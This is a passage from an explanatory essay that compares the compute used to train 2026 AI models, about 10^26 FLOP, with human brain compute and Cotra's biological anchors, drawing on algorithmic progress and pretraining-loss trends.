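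Human writing also reduces the compute a model needs. Textbooks contain the results of thousands of years of work by people who had the priors, and a model that reads them doesn't have to repeat that work. Text also contains much of what the priors supply. People write constantly about faces, falling objects and other people's motives, so a model can learn from their descriptions what a baby may partly know from birth. People learn from writing too, so this isn't an unfair advantage for machines, but the compute needed to train on human text is not the compute needed to replace human priors. A machine that had to learn without any record left by people might need far more.

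### What $10^{26}$ FLOP buys in 2026

Companies now spend enough on training to compare the anchors with real models. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from rewards, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may still have used more.

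A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP uses as much compute as 100 human lifetimes and a tenth of Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor. Models trained at this scale outperform most people at mathematics and coding. Alexander noted that by February 2026, AI systems could do tasks that take people hours and were close to handling tasks that take a day. A person, whose brain uses $10^{24}$ FLOP while growing up, has a far narrower range of knowledge than these systems.

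Language models train on thousands of times more words than even a keen reader encounters, but the difference in compute is much smaller. By the age of 20, a brain has performed about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. For a person who has encountered 400 million words, that is about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per word. A model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP on $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ words uses $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP per word, or 16 to 160 times less. This comparison is rough because the brain does a great deal besides process language.

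A comment on Cotra's 2022 update offers an explanation. An engineer can divide compute between a bigger model and more data, but a brain can't get twice as much experience without twice the lifespan or much faster neurons. A brain therefore has to make the most of scarce data by being very large, while a machine with plentiful data can be far smaller and perform as well. If so, the brain's $10^{24}$ FLOP reflects a limit on data that machines don't face, and it could overstate the compute a machine needs to reach the same ability.

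AI development has followed this path, which is close to the first of the two routes Cotra considered unlikely. Nesov guesses that some recent Claude models use about 450 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, such a model running at human reading speed would perform a few trillion FLOP per second, hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. These models also spend much of their training predicting the next token, which is about as short as a task can be.

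However, the anchors assumed the methods of 2020, and reaching the same performance now takes much less compute. If algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, $10^{26}$ FLOP today is equivalent to about $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 2020, some 70 times the median of the lifetime anchor. Cotra expected a transformative model to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, which hasn't happened. This counts only mildly against the lifetime anchor, because the anchor's range is so wide, and the economy would take time to respond to any model. But the lack of faster growth is a reason to doubt that $10^{27}$ FLOP would have been enough with the methods of 2020.

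Algorithmic progress is also the closest thing to a record of engineers making up for missing priors by trial and error. Some of it has come from better training signals rather than better prediction. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. This fits Marblestone's view that what a learner is rewarded for matters as much as how it learns, though these rewards came from engineers rather than evolution.

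Pretraining is also improving faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Loss can fall because of better methods or more compute, so the trend doesn't show how quickly the compute needed for a given ability is falling.

None of these training runs tests how much compute a machine would need to learn as a person does, from a person's experience. Companies have no reason to limit a model to 400 million words when they can give it ten trillion. They pay for whichever mixture of data and compute gives the best model for the money, a choice mostly unavailable to a child.
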